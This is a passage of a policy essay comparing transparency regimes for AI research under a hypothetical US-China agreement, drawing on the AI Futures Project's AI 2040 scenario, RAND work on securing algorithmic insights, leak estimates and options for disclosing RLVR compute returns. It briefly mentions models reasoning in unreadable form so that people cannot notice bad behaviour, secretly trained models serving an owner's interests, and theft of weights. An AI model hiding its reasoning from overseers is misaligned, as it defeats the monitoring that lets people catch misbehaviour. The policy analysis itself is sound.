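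The most detailed proposal for exchange between the United States and China is part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the two governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, from 2030 to 2040. They check each other's compliance by monitoring how data centres use their compute, so neither has to take the other's word. The group's transparency plan compares four regimes for such a world:

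1. *Total research transparency.* Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments are public almost immediately. Weights, much of the training data and some settings stay inside the data centres.
2. *Filtered transparency.* Researchers work inside a security boundary, with American and Chinese auditors. Reports can leave once both sides have approved them, and researchers can go home.
3. *Algorithmic security.* Researchers and auditors live on site and can't leave or send information out.
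4. *Shutdown.* Governments ban large-scale AI research and enforce the ban by inspecting data centres.

The group guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress comes from large datasets, which would stay secret. The figure for filtered transparency is high because researchers remember what they have worked on. The group calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts.

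Security researchers at RAND agree that methods are hard to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain them, and notes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, limits on travel and years of preparation. But the researchers also find worthwhile improvements at every level of security, including measures that resemble ordinary company practice. They don't estimate how much would leak, so the 14% is still a guess.

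### Why the AI Futures Project prefers openness

The group recommends total research transparency, even though this would help *covert projects*, meaning secret efforts to build advanced AI in breach of the agreement. It thinks bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. If research stayed secret, officials deciding whether a new training method was safe would have to rely on experts from the company that wanted to use it. If the research were public, academics and competitors could check the company's reasoning.

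Its next reason is that openness makes power harder to abuse. A company or government could secretly train a widely used model to serve its own interests, but a public record of the training would expose this.

Openness would also reduce the reward for risky research. Today's leading models reason largely in text that people can read, which helps researchers notice bad behaviour. A company might get better results by letting its model reason in numbers that nobody can read. The company would have less reason to try this if every competitor could copy the method immediately.

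The AI Futures Project also disagrees with IFP about whether a shorter lead is bad. IFP wants to preserve the American lead, while the AI Futures Project wants companies in other countries to catch up so that no single company or government controls the best AI. Two people could therefore agree that a disclosure would cut the American lead by three months and still disagree about whether to make it.

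The group admits that total transparency has drawbacks. If companies couldn't hide the results, they might avoid safety tests that could make them look bad. Leading companies and much of the US government would also probably oppose total transparency.

Its preference depends on three assumptions, none of which is true today. The first is that the United States and China have an enforceable agreement. Without one, American companies would give their methods to Chinese competitors and get no slowdown in return.

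The second is that the weights are secure, because a covert project that could steal them would not need to train its own model. The plan publishes a copy of everything that leaves the research data centres and limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. At that rate, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stored at two bytes each, would take 37 days to transfer even if nothing else were sent. The limit would slow a theft, but preventing one would require other safeguards.

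The third assumption is that the agreement limits the development of new algorithms. The group treats this as its main protection against leaks, since nobody can leak a method that nobody has invented. The table shows why it matters. It gives the increase in efficiency that a covert project would get from one year of leaks, if the group's percentages apply on a logarithmic scale:

| Regime | Share that leaks | If efficiency rises tenfold a year | If efficiency only doubles |
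|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

When efficiency rises tenfold, total transparency leaves the covert project about 60% more efficient than filtered transparency would. When efficiency only doubles, the difference is 15%. Slowing the research therefore does more than filtering it, and total transparency becomes much riskier if the limits fail. *AI 2040* gives OpenAI no good reason to publish its methods now. But its point about officials who depend on the companies' own experts applies today and supports publishing the less specific information that IFP asks for.

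### One measurement under every arrangement

The measured return to RLVR compute is a good test case, because governments need it and some rivals probably don't know it precisely. Suppose three American developers measure how much their models improve on the same tasks with ten times as much RLVR. The first gains 6 percentage points, the second 9 and the third 18. The arrangements would have these results:

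| Arrangement | What rivals learn | What the public learns | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | All three results and whose they are | The same | Rivals know whom to copy |
| Pooled average | The average, 11 points | The same | The 18 disappears |
| Publication after six months | All three results, late | The same | The results describe old models |
| Confidential report | Nothing, unless it leaks | What officials choose to say | Nobody outside can check the officials |
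| Evaluator's report | Whether returns are falling, and perhaps a range | The same, with a note on what is missing | A company redacts the best evidence or withdraws |
| Exchange between governments | Whatever their government passes on | Possibly nothing | A government sends false figures |
| Total research transparency | The results, code and experiments | The same | Covert projects get the methods too |
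| Filtered transparency | The approved summary, and what researchers remember | The approved summary | The two governments cut something important |
| Algorithmic security | Very little | Almost nothing | The few people inside miss an error |
| Shutdown | No new results | No new results | Covert projects can still use the old ones |

Participants learn slightly more from pooling than the table shows. The first developer can work out that the other two averaged 13.5 points, so it knows it is behind. But it can't tell whether both gained 13.5 or one did much better.

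The public mainly needs to know whether returns are falling at the largest scales, because that affects how fast AI will improve. Publishing the answer would also reveal it to rivals such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, but everything more specific can be kept confidential.

A public report from an evaluator, combined with a confidential one to the government, would probably do this best. The evaluator could publish that returns are not falling and that the gains ranged from about 5 to 20 points, and give each company's figure only to the government. METR has already seen reinforcement learning measurements at Anthropic, so companies will at least sometimes show them to an outsider. A rival would learn that RLVR still produces gains and that some developers get much more from it than others, but not which developers they are or how they do it.

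The earlier formula gives an estimate of how much publishing would shorten the lead. Suppose the exact results would make a rival 1.2 times as efficient by helping it divide its compute better, and there is a 50% chance that it already knows enough to do so. With tenfold growth a year, publishing them would shorten the lead by about two weeks. If the range is half as useful on a logarithmic scale, publishing only the range would shorten it by about one week.

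A six-month delay would barely reduce that loss, and a government deciding whether to limit compute would have to rely on results from models that the companies had already replaced.
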